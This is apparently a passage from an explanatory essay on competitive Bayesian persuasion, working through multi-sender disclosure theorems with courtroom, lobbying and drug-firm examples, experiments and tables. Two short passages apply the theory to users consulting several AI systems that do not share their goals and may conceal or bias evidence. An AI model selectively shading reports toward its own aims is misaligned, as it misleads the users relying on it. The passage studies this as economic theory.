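If *c* is below 4, then 1/√*c* is more than 0.5, so the excluded range covers every uncertain belief. Full revelation is again the only equilibrium, even though the attorneys' interests are no longer completely opposed. At *c* = 25, the prior of 0.3 is on the boundary of the narrower range, and silence is an equilibrium.

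A little common ground therefore does no harm in this trial, but the general result is weaker. Ravindran and Cui prove that as senders' payoffs approach zero-sum payoffs that are nonlinear for every pair of states, the information revealed in every equilibrium approaches full revelation. The theorem therefore doesn't fail as soon as opponents agree about anything, but it doesn't establish how much agreement is too much.

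Senders' interests can also conflict over some facts and align over others. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two firms advertise to a consumer who might buy from either or neither. Both products may be poor, both may be good, or only firm 2's may be good. Each firm can publish evidence about its rival's product as well as its own, as drug companies sometimes do. If the consumer knows that both products are good, each firm makes the sale about half the time. If she knows that only firm 2's is good, firm 2 makes it 99 percent of the time. If she knows that both are poor, she almost always buys nothing.

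The firms disagree about whether the buyer should believe that only firm 2's product is good, and in equilibrium she always learns whether this is true. But both firms want her to think that both products are good rather than that both are poor, and they may leave her unsure which is true. If these are the only two possibilities left, neither firm gains by adding evidence once she is about 60 percent sure that both products are good. She then knows how the products compare, but not whether either is worth buying.

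### When two states call for the same action

Even senders with completely opposed interests may have no reason to distinguish between some states. In an example from Ravindran and Cui, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist each commission a report on climate change for a politician. The threat is low, medium or high, and she can pass no law, a weak law or a strong law. The oil lobbyist gets 1 if she passes no law, 0.5 if she passes the weak one and 0 if she passes the strong one. The environmental lobbyist gets 0, 0.5 and 1 for the same choices, so their payoffs add to 1.

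The politician wants no law if the threat is low and the strong law if it is high. If the threat is medium, the weak law is worth 0.5 to her, no law is worth 0, and the strong law is worth *ρ*, which reflects her willingness to fight the oil lobby.

If *ρ* is below 0.5, she wants a different law at each threat level. Between any two levels, there is some belief at which she switches laws and the lobbyists' payoffs jump. This makes their payoffs nonlinear for every pair of levels, so she learns the exact threat level in every equilibrium.

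If *ρ* is above 0.5, the strong law is best for both a medium and a high threat, so it is also best whenever she knows the threat is one of the two, whatever odds she gives each. Those odds don't affect the lobbyists' payoffs, so neither lobbyist would gain by revealing which it is. There is therefore an equilibrium in which they tell her only whether the threat is low. She doesn't learn whether a threat is medium or high, but she still passes the right law every time.

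*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a serious limitation. The paper studies a user who consults several AI systems, none of which shares her goals. In a standard model, the condition for full revelation can hold only if the receiver has a different best action in every state, so it fails whenever there are more states than actions. A politician choosing among three laws, for example, must want the same law for at least two of four threat levels. In most real decisions, states far outnumber actions, which rules out full revelation as a general prediction. The paper replaces the condition with a different assumption, which requires only the misaligned parts of the systems' goals to cancel out.

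The objection matters less for the receiver than it may seem to. Ravindran and Cui show that when one receiver chooses from finitely many actions, zero-sum senders will generically leave two states indistinguishable only if the same action is best in both. She therefore learns enough to choose as well as if she knew the true state. They conclude that someone who can add one more expert to a panel should pick the one who disagrees most with the rest.

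I think this reply succeeds for a single decision, but it depends on the word "generically", which here means that nobody is indifferent between two actions in any state. Suppose *ρ* is below 0.5, so the politician wants the weak law for a medium threat and the strong law for a high one. Suppose also that both lobbyists care only about whether she passes a law, and that she would always pass one if she knew the threat wasn't low. The lobbyists are still completely opposed, but they have no reason to help her choose between the two laws. If she thinks a medium threat is somewhat more likely than a high one, she may pass the weak law and sometimes be wrong. This indifference is a special case mathematically, since a small change in payoffs would remove it, but in practice two sides often fight over one part of a decision and ignore the rest.

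Information that is enough for one decision may be too little for the next. If the politician wants the strong law for both a medium and a high threat, she can choose correctly without learning which it is. A coastal town that uses the same reports to decide how high to build its sea wall may need to know. Full revelation would have given the town that information too.

### Several receivers

When several people decide together, opposed senders may reveal more than the decision seems to require, and this can leave most of the group worse off. Ravindran and Cui give an example in which two politicians compete for the votes of three people, and there are two equally likely states. Voter 1 mildly prefers politician 1 in the first state and strongly prefers politician 2 in the second. Voter 2 strongly prefers politician 2 in the first state and mildly prefers politician 1 in the second. Voter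 3 always prefers politician 1.

Suppose a mild preference is worth 1 and a strong one is worth 3. Without evidence, voters 1 and 2 both choose politician 2, because each has an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1 compared with politician 1. If everyone knows the state, one of them always joins voter 3, and politician 1 wins.

Politician 1 wins in both states if the voters know the truth, but loses if the probability of the second state is between 1/4 and 3/4. His payoff is the same at both ends of the range of beliefs and lower in the middle, so it is nonlinear and full revelation is the only equilibrium. Voters 1 and 2 are each worse off by 1 on average than if they knew nothing. More evidence can't hurt a rational person deciding alone, but it can hurt here because it changes how the other voters behave.

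The example also limits how far the objection from Collina and colleagues applies. The election has the same result in both states, yet the politicians still reveal everything. This couldn't happen with a single receiver, because an action that is best in each of two states is also best when she is unsure which is true.

### A laboratory test

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, tested the prediction for opposed senders on 197 students. A box held three red balls and seven blue ones, and the receiver earned money by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random. In one version, a single sender wanted the receiver to guess red and could choose a device that always reported the true colour, a device that reported red for every red ball and for 20 percent of blue ones, or no device. Senders chose the biased device 66 percent of the time, roughly as theory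 predicts for a lone sender.

In the other version, a second sender wanted the receiver to guess blue. After seeing the first sender's device and its report, he could choose an accurate device, one biased towards blue, or none. In the only equilibrium, the first sender chooses the accurate device, because the second would otherwise counter him too often.

Wu and Ye measured how informative the evidence was by how often a receiver who used it perfectly would guess right. She would be right 70 percent of the time with no evidence, 87.9 percent with one sender, and 95.6 percent with two. Receivers' actual success rate rose from 86 percent with one sender to 93 percent with two. Competition made the evidence more informative, but not fully informative.

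Competition also didn't work quite as the theory predicts. First senders used the biased device less often than lone senders did, but it was still their most common choice. About three quarters of the improvement came from the evidence that the second sender added, and only a quarter from greater openness by the first. Wu and Ye attribute this to mistakes later in the game. Second senders didn't always choose the best reply to a biased report, and receivers didn't always interpret conflicting reports correctly. As a result, first senders earned as much from the biased device as from the accurate one. The threat of exposure deters a sender from bias only if his opponent and the receiver use evidence well enough.

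## Experiments that are independent given the truth

Gentzkow and Kamenica's proof that opposed senders must reveal everything assumes that each sender can aim his evidence at his rival's errors. For example, a prosecutor can choose to test only those defendants whom the defence attorney's evidence has nearly cleared. In practice the two sides often work separately, as when two lobbyists hire different scientists who collect their own data. Ravindran and Cui found that zero-sum senders still have to reveal the truth when nobody can tailor his investigation to the results of another's. This holds under essentially the same condition on payoffs, but for a different reason.

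### What a sender loses

Two experiments are *conditionally independent* if, once we know the state, learning the result of one doesn't help us predict the result of the other. Their results can still be correlated. Suppose two prosecutors run separate investigations, each of which incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. Each incriminates 60 percent of all defendants, but the second incriminates 71 percent of those the first incriminates, because half of them are guilty. Conditional independence only rules out a link between the investigations' errors, so an innocent person whom the first incriminates still has a 3/7 chance of being incriminated by the second, the same as any other innocent person.

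*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) makes the same assumption about senders who already hold evidence and decide only whether to show it. Most earlier work on such senders assumed they all had the same information.

Independence makes it easy to combine evidence. Call the belief that the receiver would hold after seeing only one sender's result her *interim belief*. If one result alone would move her from the prior π to *x*, and the other alone would move her from π to *y*, then the two together move her to

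posterior = (1 − π)*xy* ÷ (*xy* − π*x* − π*y* + π).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence:

posterior odds = (odds at *x* × odds at *y*) ÷ prior odds.

We divide by the prior odds because both interim beliefs already include them. If both prosecutors incriminate a defendant, each interim belief is 0.5, or odds of 1. The prior odds are 3/7, so the posterior odds are 7/3 and the judge's belief in guilt is 0.7. If the errors could overlap in any way, the two interim beliefs would not determine her final belief, which could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

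To see what a sender loses under independence, suppose the defence attorney runs a test that leaves the judge's belief at 0.2 in five cases out of six and at 0.8 in the sixth. The judge will convict in the cases at 0.8, so the prosecutor wants more evidence only about the cases at 0.2. If he can tailor his investigation to the test result, he examines only those cases and incriminates all of the guilty defendants and a quarter of the innocent ones. The judge's belief in those cases moves to 0 or 0.5, and she convicts 50 percent of all defendants.

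If his investigation has to be independent, he must run it on everyone. His best investigation still incriminates all of the guilty and a quarter of the innocent, but it also clears some innocent people whom the judge would have convicted on the defence's evidence, so the conviction rate is 47.5 percent instead of 50.

This disadvantage disappears when the rival's evidence leaves the judge with only one uncertain belief, because the sender can then design his test for that belief. In general, though, a test that helps a sender at one belief may hurt him at another. We can therefore no longer find the equilibria by checking each belief separately, as Gentzkow and Kamenica do. Noisy evidence could conceivably persist between opponents simply because neither can respond to it precisely enough.

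### How the attorneys undercut each other

The example of the prosecutor and the defence attorney shows why it no longer holds. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Suppose the prosecutor runs his favourite investigation, which incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The defence attorney responds with an independent test that conclusively exposes 10 percent of the guilty and finds nothing on anyone else.

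The defence attorney proves some defendants guilty because those who pass his test look a little more innocent. The test exposes 3 of the 30 guilty people, which leaves 27 guilty people among the 57 defendants whom the prosecutor has incriminated and the defence has not exposed. The judge puts the probability that each of them is guilty at 27/57, or 0.47, so she acquits them all. Convictions fall from 60 percent to 3 percent.

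The prosecutor can win back most of the lost convictions by being slightly more accurate. If he incriminates 27 of the innocent instead of 30, the judge again faces equal numbers of guilty and innocent people and convicts all 54. The judge also convicts the 3 guilty people whom the defence exposed, for a total of 57. The defence attorney would then want to expose slightly more than 10 percent of the guilty, and the prosecutor would again want to be more accurate.

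If the defence exposes a share *e* of the guilty, the prosecutor's best reply gives a conviction rate of

0.3*e* + 2 × 0.3(1 − *e*) = 0.6 − 0.3*e*.

The first term counts the people whom the defence exposes. The second counts the remaining guilty people and an equal number of innocent ones.

| Share of the guilty that the defence exposes | Share of the innocent that the prosecutor's best reply incriminates | Convictions after that reply | Convictions if the defence then exposes slightly more |
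|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 60% | just over 0% |
| 10% | 39% | 57% | just over 3% |
| 50% | 21% | 45% | just over 15% |
| 90% | 4% | 33% | just over 27% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 30% (nothing left to expose) |

In the model, the attorneys choose once and simultaneously, so they don't go through these rounds. The replies show only that none of the noisy combinations in the table is an equilibrium. The last two columns differ by 0.6(1 − *e*), so one attorney always has something to gain until the evidence reveals everything.

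### The theorem for two states

The table covers only very simple tests, but an attorney could run one with dozens of possible results, each leaving the judge with a different belief. Ravindran and Cui's theorem covers these tests too. If the senders are zero-sum and each can run any independent experiment, the receiver learns the state in every equilibrium exactly when, for every pair of states, at least one sender's payoff over beliefs is nonlinear between those two states. With two states, this condition only requires that some sender cares what evidence the receiver sees.

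The proof compares each sender's payoff with what he would get from full revelation. If the judge's belief in guilt is 0.8, she convicts, whereas full revelation would lead to a conviction 80 percent of the time. The prosecutor therefore gets 0.2 more than under full revelation, and the defence attorney gets 0.2 less. At a belief of 0.4 she acquits, so the prosecutor gets 0.4 less. The prosecutor does better than under full revelation when the belief is at least 0.5 and below 1, and the defence attorney does better when it is above 0 and below 0.5. At 0 and 1, each gets the same payoff as under full revelation.

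The first step is to show that in equilibrium each sender's average payoff equals his payoff under full revelation. Each sender can secure that payoff by revealing everything himself, so none of them accepts less. Their gains and losses add up to zero, so none of them can get more. The conviction rate is therefore exactly 30 percent in every equilibrium of the trial. This doesn't yet prove that the judge learns the truth, because she might convict the right number of people but not the right ones.

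Next, consider a single result of the prosecutor's experiment, with interim belief *x*. In equilibrium, no such result would put him ahead on average over everything the defence might find, whether or not his current experiment can produce it. Suppose one would, and that *x* is above the prior π. Then he could switch to an experiment that leads either to *x*, with probability π/*x*, or to certainty of innocence. He would be ahead on average at *x* and level at certainty of innocence, and so ahead overall, which the first step rules out. If *x* is below the prior, he can pair it with certainty of guilt instead.

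Suppose the defence attorney's evidence sometimes leaves the judge uncertain, and let *y* be the lowest of the uncertain interim beliefs it can produce. The prosecutor chooses evidence of guilt just strong enough that *x* and *y* together put the judge's belief at 0.5. Any other uncertain result from the defence is less favourable to the defendant than *y*, so it leaves her belief above 0.5 but still below 1. The prosecutor is therefore ahead whenever the defence's result is uncertain and level whenever it is conclusive, so he is ahead on average, which the second step rules out. The defence attorney must therefore reveal everything.

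We can check this against the defence test that led to beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8. The odds at 0.2 are 1/4. To bring the posterior odds up to 1, the prosecutor needs interim odds of (3/7) ÷ (1/4) = 12/7, so *x* is about 0.63. The investigation that leads to beliefs of 0 or 0.63 incriminates all of the guilty and a quarter of the innocent. It gets him convictions in 47.5 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent under full revelation.

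The same argument works with the roles reversed, so the prosecutor must reveal everything too. In every equilibrium of this trial, each attorney's evidence is enough on its own to establish the truth. If the defence revealed everything while the prosecutor kept to his 60 percent scheme, the defence could do better by exposing only 10 percent of the guilty, which would cut convictions from 30 percent to 3 percent.

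A sender in this proof needs much less control than one who can correlate his evidence freely. He relies on one piece of evidence strong enough to outweigh all of the rival's inconclusive results.

However, the gain from doing so can be very small. Suppose the defence's test already leaves the judge either certain of guilt or 99 percent sure of innocence. The prosecutor would need an investigation that incriminated only 1 in 99 innocent people, and it would raise convictions from 30 percent to 30.7 percent. In the model, he does it for any gain.

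### Other payoffs, more states and richer evidence

In the trial, each attorney is ahead at beliefs right next to one of the two certainties. This may not hold for other payoffs. If the prosecutor were behind at beliefs close to 1, the defence attorney would be ahead there and could use the same argument. If both are level at all beliefs close to 0 and 1, we take the belief closest to 1 at which either sender is ahead. That sender chooses his evidence so that the lowest uncertain posterior lands there and the others land above it, where both senders are level. (If he is ahead just below that belief but not at it, he aims slightly lower.) The argument fails only for payoffs under which a sender switches between ahead and behind infinitely often near certainty, and Ravindran and Cui exclude these by assumption.

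With more than two senders, each can treat the others' evidence as one large experiment. With more than two states, a sender considers a result that rules out all but two of them. Once the receiver sees that result, the other senders' evidence can affect only the odds between those two states, so the two-state argument applies. Repeating this for every pair gives the general theorem, provided that each experiment can have at least as many results as there are states.

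The proof also needs a lowest uncertain belief, which may not exist if an experiment can have infinitely many results. In that case, a slightly stronger condition still guarantees full revelation. For every pair of states, some sender's payoff curve must start or finish with a different slope from the straight line between the two certainties. The prosecutor's curve meets this condition because it is flat near both ends, while the line rises from 0 to 1.

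The theorem still holds if senders have correlated experiments available as well as all the independent ones. This matters because perfect independence is rare. In US federal criminal cases, for example, the prosecutor may have to disclose certain evidence before the trial, so the defence can partly base its own search on what the prosecutor found. The rivals' experiments can be correlated with one another because the proof requires only that a sender who wants to deviate can run a test that ignores what the others found. A defence attorney can do this by ignoring the prosecutor's disclosures.

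The theorem therefore covers fully independent evidence, freely correlated evidence and everything in between. It includes the earlier zero-sum result of Gentzkow and Kamenica, apart from the technical restriction on payoffs. The result holds however well opposed senders can tailor their evidence to each other's, as long as each could also investigate on his own.

### Repeating one imperfect test

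Few real senders can run whatever experiment they like. Ravindran and Cui also consider two lobbyists who can choose only the size of a study. A bill would restrict a chemical used in household goods. The manufacturers' lobbyist wants the bill to fail, and a consumer advocate wants it to pass. Each has a scientist who can give the same standard test to as many people as the lobbyist asks for. No single test settles whether the chemical is harmful, but enough tests can bring us as close to certainty as we like.

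Suppose the prior probability of harm is 0.3, the politician passes the bill if her belief in harm is at least 0.5, and each test points to the truth 80 percent of the time. Each test that points to harm multiplies the odds of harm by 4, and each test that points to safety divides them by 4. The prior odds are 3/7, so the politician passes the bill exactly when more tests point to harm than to safety. The table shows how often she passes it for each total number of people the two scientists test.

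| People tested in total | Chance that the bill passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0% |
| 2 | 22.0% |
| 3 | 34.2% |
| 4 | 26.5% |
| 5 | 32.3% |
| 6 | 28.2% |

An odd total favours the consumer advocate, because a bare majority is enough to pass the bill. An even total favours the manufacturers, because the results may be tied, and a tie leaves the politician at the prior. The chance stays above 30 percent for every odd total and below it for every even one. So whatever the total is, one of the lobbyists would gain by asking his scientist to test one more person. No finite study is an equilibrium, and the only stable outcome is the limit in which the politician learns the truth. (The model lets each lobbyist choose this limit directly, since otherwise there might be no equilibrium at all.)

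The general result follows similar logic, though without such a neat alternation. The receiver chooses from finitely many actions, and senders may randomize among finitely many study sizes. For generic payoffs, every equilibrium of this kind reveals the state if at least two states call for different actions and repeating the test eventually distinguishes any two states.

In one respect this result goes further than the main theorem. Opposed senders who can choose any experiment may leave two states indistinguishable if both call for the same action. A lobbyist who can only enlarge his study can't choose which facts it reveals, so in settling the question on which the lobbyists disagree, he also settles the others.

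The lobbyists in this example have few options, but they can choose evidence as strong as they want. If senders can choose only from a short list of weak tests, competition can even reduce what the receiver learns.

### When opponents share a small interest

The theorem assumes that one sender's gain is exactly another's loss. When this is only nearly true, the first step of the proof still limits what a sender can gain. A sender can always reveal everything, so he never accepts less than his full-revelation payoff. Anything he gets beyond that must come from what the senders jointly gain by keeping the receiver uncertain.

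In the trial of the confessed terrorist, both attorneys put a weight of *c* on keeping the CIA's methods secret. Suppose *c* is 0.1. Secrecy is then worth at most 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.021 to each attorney, which is its value if the judge learns nothing. The prosecutor won't accept a conviction rate more than 2.1 percentage points below the 30 percent that full revelation would give him, and the defence attorney won't accept one more than 2.1 points above it. Every equilibrium therefore has a conviction rate between 27.9 and 32.1 percent.

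The robustness theorem of Ravindran and Cui extends this reasoning from payoffs to information. As the shared interest shrinks, the amount by which any sender can be ahead in equilibrium shrinks too. If the evidence stayed noisy, some sender could still gain by countering it with near-conclusive evidence, and that gain would not shrink. It would eventually exceed what he could be getting in equilibrium, so he would deviate. The noise must therefore disappear as the shared interest does.

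Some shared interests, even large ones, favour disclosure. Suppose a jury convicts if its belief in guilt is at least 0.9, acquits if it is at most 0.3, and otherwise fails to reach a verdict. A mistrial costs both sides time and money, so their combined payoff is lower than after a verdict. If the evidence sometimes led to a mistrial, at least one attorney would do better by revealing everything, so mistrials never happen in equilibrium. Without mistrials, the attorneys' payoffs add up to zero, so the argument about near-conclusive evidence applies and the jury always learns the truth.

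Senders can also share a strong interest in what the receiver believes about one fact and still reveal another. In a second example, two firms advertise to a consumer who will buy exactly one car. She doesn't know which car is better or how much a car is worth to her, and she pays what she expects it to be worth. Both firms want her to value cars highly, but this affects only how much the firm that makes the sale earns. For any given valuation, one firm's sale is the other's loss, so in every equilibrium she learns which car is better, though she may not learn how much a car is worth to her.

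### When more competition reveals less

Independence matters further from the zero-sum case. When senders can freely correlate their experiments, adding a sender never makes the set of equilibrium outcomes less informative. With independent experiments, Ravindran and Cui can guarantee something similar only if the enlarged group is zero-sum. Otherwise, they report, an extra sender can create an equilibrium strictly less informative than every equilibrium without that sender.

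An artificial example shows how this can happen. Two states are equally likely. The first sender gets 1 if the receiver's belief ends up at exactly 0.25 or 0.75, gets 0 if it ends up between 0.3 and 0.7, and loses 10 anywhere else. When he is the only sender, he runs an experiment that moves the belief to 0.25 or 0.75, so a receiver who has to guess the state is right 75 percent of the time.

A second sender now joins, who gets 1 if the belief ends up at exactly 0.49 or 0.51 and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, he runs an experiment that leads to those two beliefs, which gives him his maximum payoff, and the first sender stays silent. The first sender can no longer hit his targets reliably, because each result of his own experiment would now lead to two possible beliefs. If one of them is 0.75, the other is about 0.73 or 0.76, where he loses 10. He does better by revealing nothing, and the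 receiver guesses right only 51 percent of the time.

If the first sender could correlate his evidence with the second's, this equilibrium would disappear. He would design one test for cases at 0.49 and another for cases at 0.51, and reach 0.25 or 0.75 from both. The second sender's evidence contains almost no information, but its noise keeps the first sender from hitting 0.25 or 0.75 exactly, and he can't correct for that noise because his evidence must be independent.

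Greater disagreement between two senders shrinks the set of equilibria towards full revelation if their evidence can be freely correlated. Ravindran and Cui find that with independent evidence it can instead produce strictly less informative equilibria, even though the truth must come out when the senders become completely opposed. I think this seriously limits the theorem's practical value. Someone who replaces two mildly opposed advisers with two more strongly opposed ones can't be sure of learning more unless the new pair are close to zero-sum.

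Independence can also help the receiver when the senders all want the same thing. If two identical prosecutors run the 60 percent scheme independently, the judge convicts only the people whom both incriminate, namely the 30 guilty and about 13 of the innocent, so the conviction rate drops to 43 percent. Wu (2017), in *Non-Competing Persuaders*, proves that when two or more persuaders with independent tests all want the same action, there are always equilibria in which the decision-maker benefits from their evidence. But each prosecutor would rather drop his investigation than run it alongside his colleague's. If one runs the scheme and the other stays silent, the conviction rate returns to 60 percent, and neither has a reason to change.

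## Limits on what each sender can investigate

Most of the results so far assume that each sender could reveal the whole truth by himself, but many real senders can't. A drug company may have trial data only on its own product, and a job applicant has no evidence about the other applicants. In the version of *Competition in Persuasion* published in 2017, Gentzkow and Kamenica give each sender his own list of available experiments and ask what the lists must contain for competition to reveal at least as much information as collusion.

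### Two drug firms

Their opening example has two firms, each selling a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working for any given patient, independently of whether the other drug works. Half the patients always buy whichever drug seems more likely to work. The other half are sceptical and buy that drug only if it seems more than 50 percent likely to work. Each firm either stays silent or publishes a test that shows every patient whether its drug will work for him. The table gives the share of all patients who buy from firm 1 and from firm 2, in that order.

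| | Firm 2 stays silent | Firm 2 tests its drug |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 stays silent | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Firm 1 tests its drug | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Suppose only firm 2 tests. The 20 percent of patients for whom its drug works all buy it. The other 80 percent learn that it won't work for them. The sceptics among them buy nothing, and the rest buy from firm 1, whose untested drug still has a 20 percent chance of working. Firm 1 therefore sells to 40 percent of all patients without publishing anything.

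A firm sells more by staying silent, whether its rival stays silent (0.25 instead of 0.20) or tests (0.40 instead of 0.34). So both stay silent, although both would sell more if both tested. If they coordinated, they would test both drugs, because only test results persuade the sceptics to buy. Competition also hurts patients, because those who always buy get a drug that works 20 percent of the time instead of 36 percent, and the sceptics get no drug.

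If each firm can also test its rival's drug, doing so raises its sales from 0.25 to 0.40 when nobody has tested its own drug, and from 0.20 to 0.34 when somebody has. Each firm therefore tests the other's drug, and the patients learn everything. Only the list of available experiments has changed, not the firms' aims or the patients' habits.

### When competition can't do worse than collusion

An outcome is feasible if some combination of the senders' experiments produces it. When senders have limited lists of experiments, a setting is still Blackwell-connected if, whatever the others have chosen, each sender can alone bring about any feasible outcome that is more informative than what the others reveal. The drug firms' original setting is not Blackwell-connected, because firm 1 can't inform patients about drug 2.

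Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that this property is exactly what competition needs. In a Blackwell-connected setting, the outcome that colluding senders would choose is never more informative than an equilibrium, whatever the senders' preferences. In any other setting, there are preferences for which it is. (They define the collusive outcome as the one with the highest total payoff and assume there is only one.)

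One half of the proof reuses the collusion argument for unrestricted experiments. The other half starts from a setting in which some sender can't reach a certain more informative outcome while the others run certain experiments. The proof assigns him a payoff of 1 at that outcome, 0 if he adds nothing to the others' experiments, and −1 everywhere else, and it makes the other senders indifferent to everything. His best choice is then to add nothing, although colluding senders would pick the more informative outcome.

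These payoffs are artificial because they depend directly on outcomes rather than on what the receiver does. Gentzkow and Kamenica leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough when payoffs depend on the receiver's actions.

| What each of two senders can do | Blackwell-connected? |
|---|---|
| Repeat a standard test on as many people as he likes | Yes |
| Reveal any facts from a common list | Yes |
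| Reveal everything or nothing | Yes |
| Repeat the test on at most ten people | No, because together they can test twenty |
| Repeat the test, but on at least two people if he tests anyone | No, because he can't raise a total of two to three |
| Report only on his own product | No, because he can't supply the other's report |

The repeated tests in the first row are conditionally independent, so a setting can be Blackwell-connected even if no sender can aim his evidence at a rival's errors. The row about testing at least two people shows that being able to reveal everything alone isn't always enough. A sender in that setting can match any total the senders could reach together, but he can't always add the small amount he wants. He doesn't need such fine control when every sender either always likes more information or always likes less. The theorem then requires only that each could reveal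 at least as much alone as all of them could together.

A regulator could apply this to a proposed joint venture between the drug firms. If each firm can pay for trials of both drugs on as many patients as it likes, letting the firms coordinate can't leave patients better informed, whatever demand looks like. If each can test only its own drug, whether coordination can leave patients better informed depends on demand.

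Limiting the amount of evidence each sender can produce can do the same damage as limiting its subject. Suppose two food firms can each fund research on the safety of genetically modified crops. One sells modified food and gains from anything that reduces the public's uncertainty, while its rival loses a smaller amount. If the first firm could settle the question alone, it would. But if each firm's budget caps the precision of its research, the first spends up to its cap and the rival spends nothing, so the public gets half the precision that the two would provide if they colluded. The first firm would be willing to pay its rival to do research too, but the model doesn't allow such a contract.

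Senders with identical aims can also fail to reveal what they all want known. Suppose several firms would like the public to know two particular facts, but would rather it knew neither than only one. The public learns both if each firm can reveal both. But if each can reveal only one, there is an equilibrium in which every firm stays silent, because a firm that spoke alone would leave the public knowing just one fact.

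If senders run separate tests, an extra sender may not help the receiver, even in a Blackwell-connected setting. Suppose sender 1 likes a total of zero tests best and two next, sender 2 likes one best and two next, and both dislike every other total. Two tests can't be an equilibrium, because one of the senders would rather run fewer. Zero and one can't be equilibria either, because one of the senders would add a test, so every equilibrium has at least three. But if a third sender who doesn't care about the result runs two tests, the first two senders are content to run none, and the receiver sees only two tests.

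### A poor list of experiments

Ravindran and Cui prove that zero-sum senders fully reveal the state when they can run any independent experiment, even though that setting isn't Blackwell-connected. But they also construct an example in which two zero-sum senders with short lists of experiments reveal less than either would alone.

There are two equally likely states. Sender 1 wins 1 from sender 2 if the receiver's belief ends up at exactly 0.25 or 0.75, and sender 2 wins 1 from sender 1 if it ends up at exactly 0.26 or 0.74. At any other belief, neither wins anything. Sender 1 has a strong experiment that moves the belief to 0.25 or 0.75, and sender 2 has one that moves it to 0.26 or 0.74. Each can also stay silent or run a very weak experiment that moves the belief to about 0.487 or 0.513. All the experiments are independent. The table gives sender 1's expected winnings.

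| | Sender 2 silent | Sender 2 strong | Sender 2 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 silent | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Sender 1 strong | 1 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Sender 1 weak | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

The weak experiment is useful only for spoiling the rival's strong one. If sender 1's strong experiment puts the belief at 0.75, sender 2's weak evidence moves it either to 0.76, where nobody wins, or to 0.74, where sender 2 wins. Unless the senders randomise, the only equilibrium is for both to run the weak experiment. A receiver who guesses the state is then right 51 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent with sender 1 alone and 74 percent with sender 2 alone.

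This equilibrium would remain even if both senders could reveal everything. Each would earn 0 by doing so, which is what they already get, so neither has a reason to switch. A truthful equilibrium would also exist, but the receiver couldn't be sure the senders would play it.

The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem lets each sender run *any* independent experiment. Suppose sender 1 could borrow sender 2's strong experiment. Sender 2's weak evidence would then push a belief of 0.74 either up to 0.75, where sender 1 wins, or down to 0.73, where nobody does. Sender 1 would win 0.51 on average instead of 0, and the uninformative equilibrium would collapse. The borrowed experiment is just as independent as the others, so independence can't be what was hiding the truth. The senders simply had too few experiments to exploit each other's weak evidence. (Different lists aren't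 essential either. Ravindran and Cui say that a more cumbersome version works with the same list for both.)

The lists don't have to contain everything. In the case of the two lobbyists, it is enough that each can repeat one imperfect test as often as he likes. Ravindran and Cui give another simple list that works, in which each sender chooses the probability that his report gives the true state. Otherwise the report names a state drawn at random from the prior, and the receiver can't tell which has happened. She learns the state in every equilibrium under the same conditions as with the repeated test. With either list, a sender can reveal everything or stop just short of it, so he can produce the near-conclusive evidence that outweighs a rival's noise.

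### Senders who can test only their own proposals

Like the drug firms, many senders compete to be chosen and each have evidence only about themselves. Examples include grant applicants and AI systems that can report only on their own work. We saw earlier that two sellers whose products are each good with probability 0.3 won't both tell the truth. In *Limited Capacity in Project Selection*, Boleslavsky and Cotton (2015) worked out what such senders do instead.

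In their model, an organisation can fund one of two proposals. It picks the one it thinks is more likely to be good, provided that it puts that probability at or above some threshold. The table applies their formulas to two equally promising proposals and a threshold of 0.5.

| Prior for each proposal | Evidence proves it bad | Belief ends up between the threshold and an upper limit | Evidence proves it good |
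|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56.6% | 43.4% (0.5 to 0.88) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 24.3% (0.5 to 0.79) | 34.3% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0% | 70% |

In the middle range, all beliefs are equally likely. Each applicant spreads out his results so that his rival's chance of winning rises in proportion to the organisation's belief in the rival's proposal. Because this payoff is linear, the rival has nothing to gain by changing his evidence.

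Applicants tell the whole truth only if *q*, the prior probability that a proposal is good, is at least 2/3, because weak evidence loses to a rival who proves his proposal good. Suppose my rival is truthful. If I prove my proposal good, I win whenever his is bad and half the time when his is good, so my chance is 1 − *q*/2. If I leave the organisation's belief at 0.5, I win only when his is bad, with probability 1 − *q*, but I can produce that belief twice as often as I can produce proof. Telling the truth is therefore at least as good for me if 1 − *q*/2 is at least 2(1 − *q*), which means that *q* is at least 2/3.

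Competition helps the organisation even when it doesn't bring out the whole truth. Suppose each proposal has a prior probability of 0.3 of being good and the organisation has enough money for both. Each applicant then acts like the lone prosecutor, so half of what the organisation funds is bad and it gains nothing from the evidence. With money for only one proposal, it funds something 68 percent of the time, and 71 percent of what it funds is good. Boleslavsky and Cotton prove that the organisation always does better with the smaller budget if neither prior is above the threshold. If both proposals are very likely to be good, it would rather have money for both.

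Having more applicants also helps the receiver. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive Information Disclosure by Multiple Senders*, found that when senders are equally promising, there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and in it each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows. Senders disclose everything only as their number approaches infinity. The next table shows the results for a receiver who must pick exactly one proposal when each is good with probability 0.1, using a formula that Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025) derive from this equilibrium in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*.

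| Senders | Highest belief in any proposal | Chance that the chosen proposal is good | The same chance under full revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 28% | 41% |
| 10 | 1 | 53% | 65% |

Without evidence, the chance would be 10 percent regardless of the number of senders. Most of the benefit of having ten senders therefore remains even though they conceal evidence.

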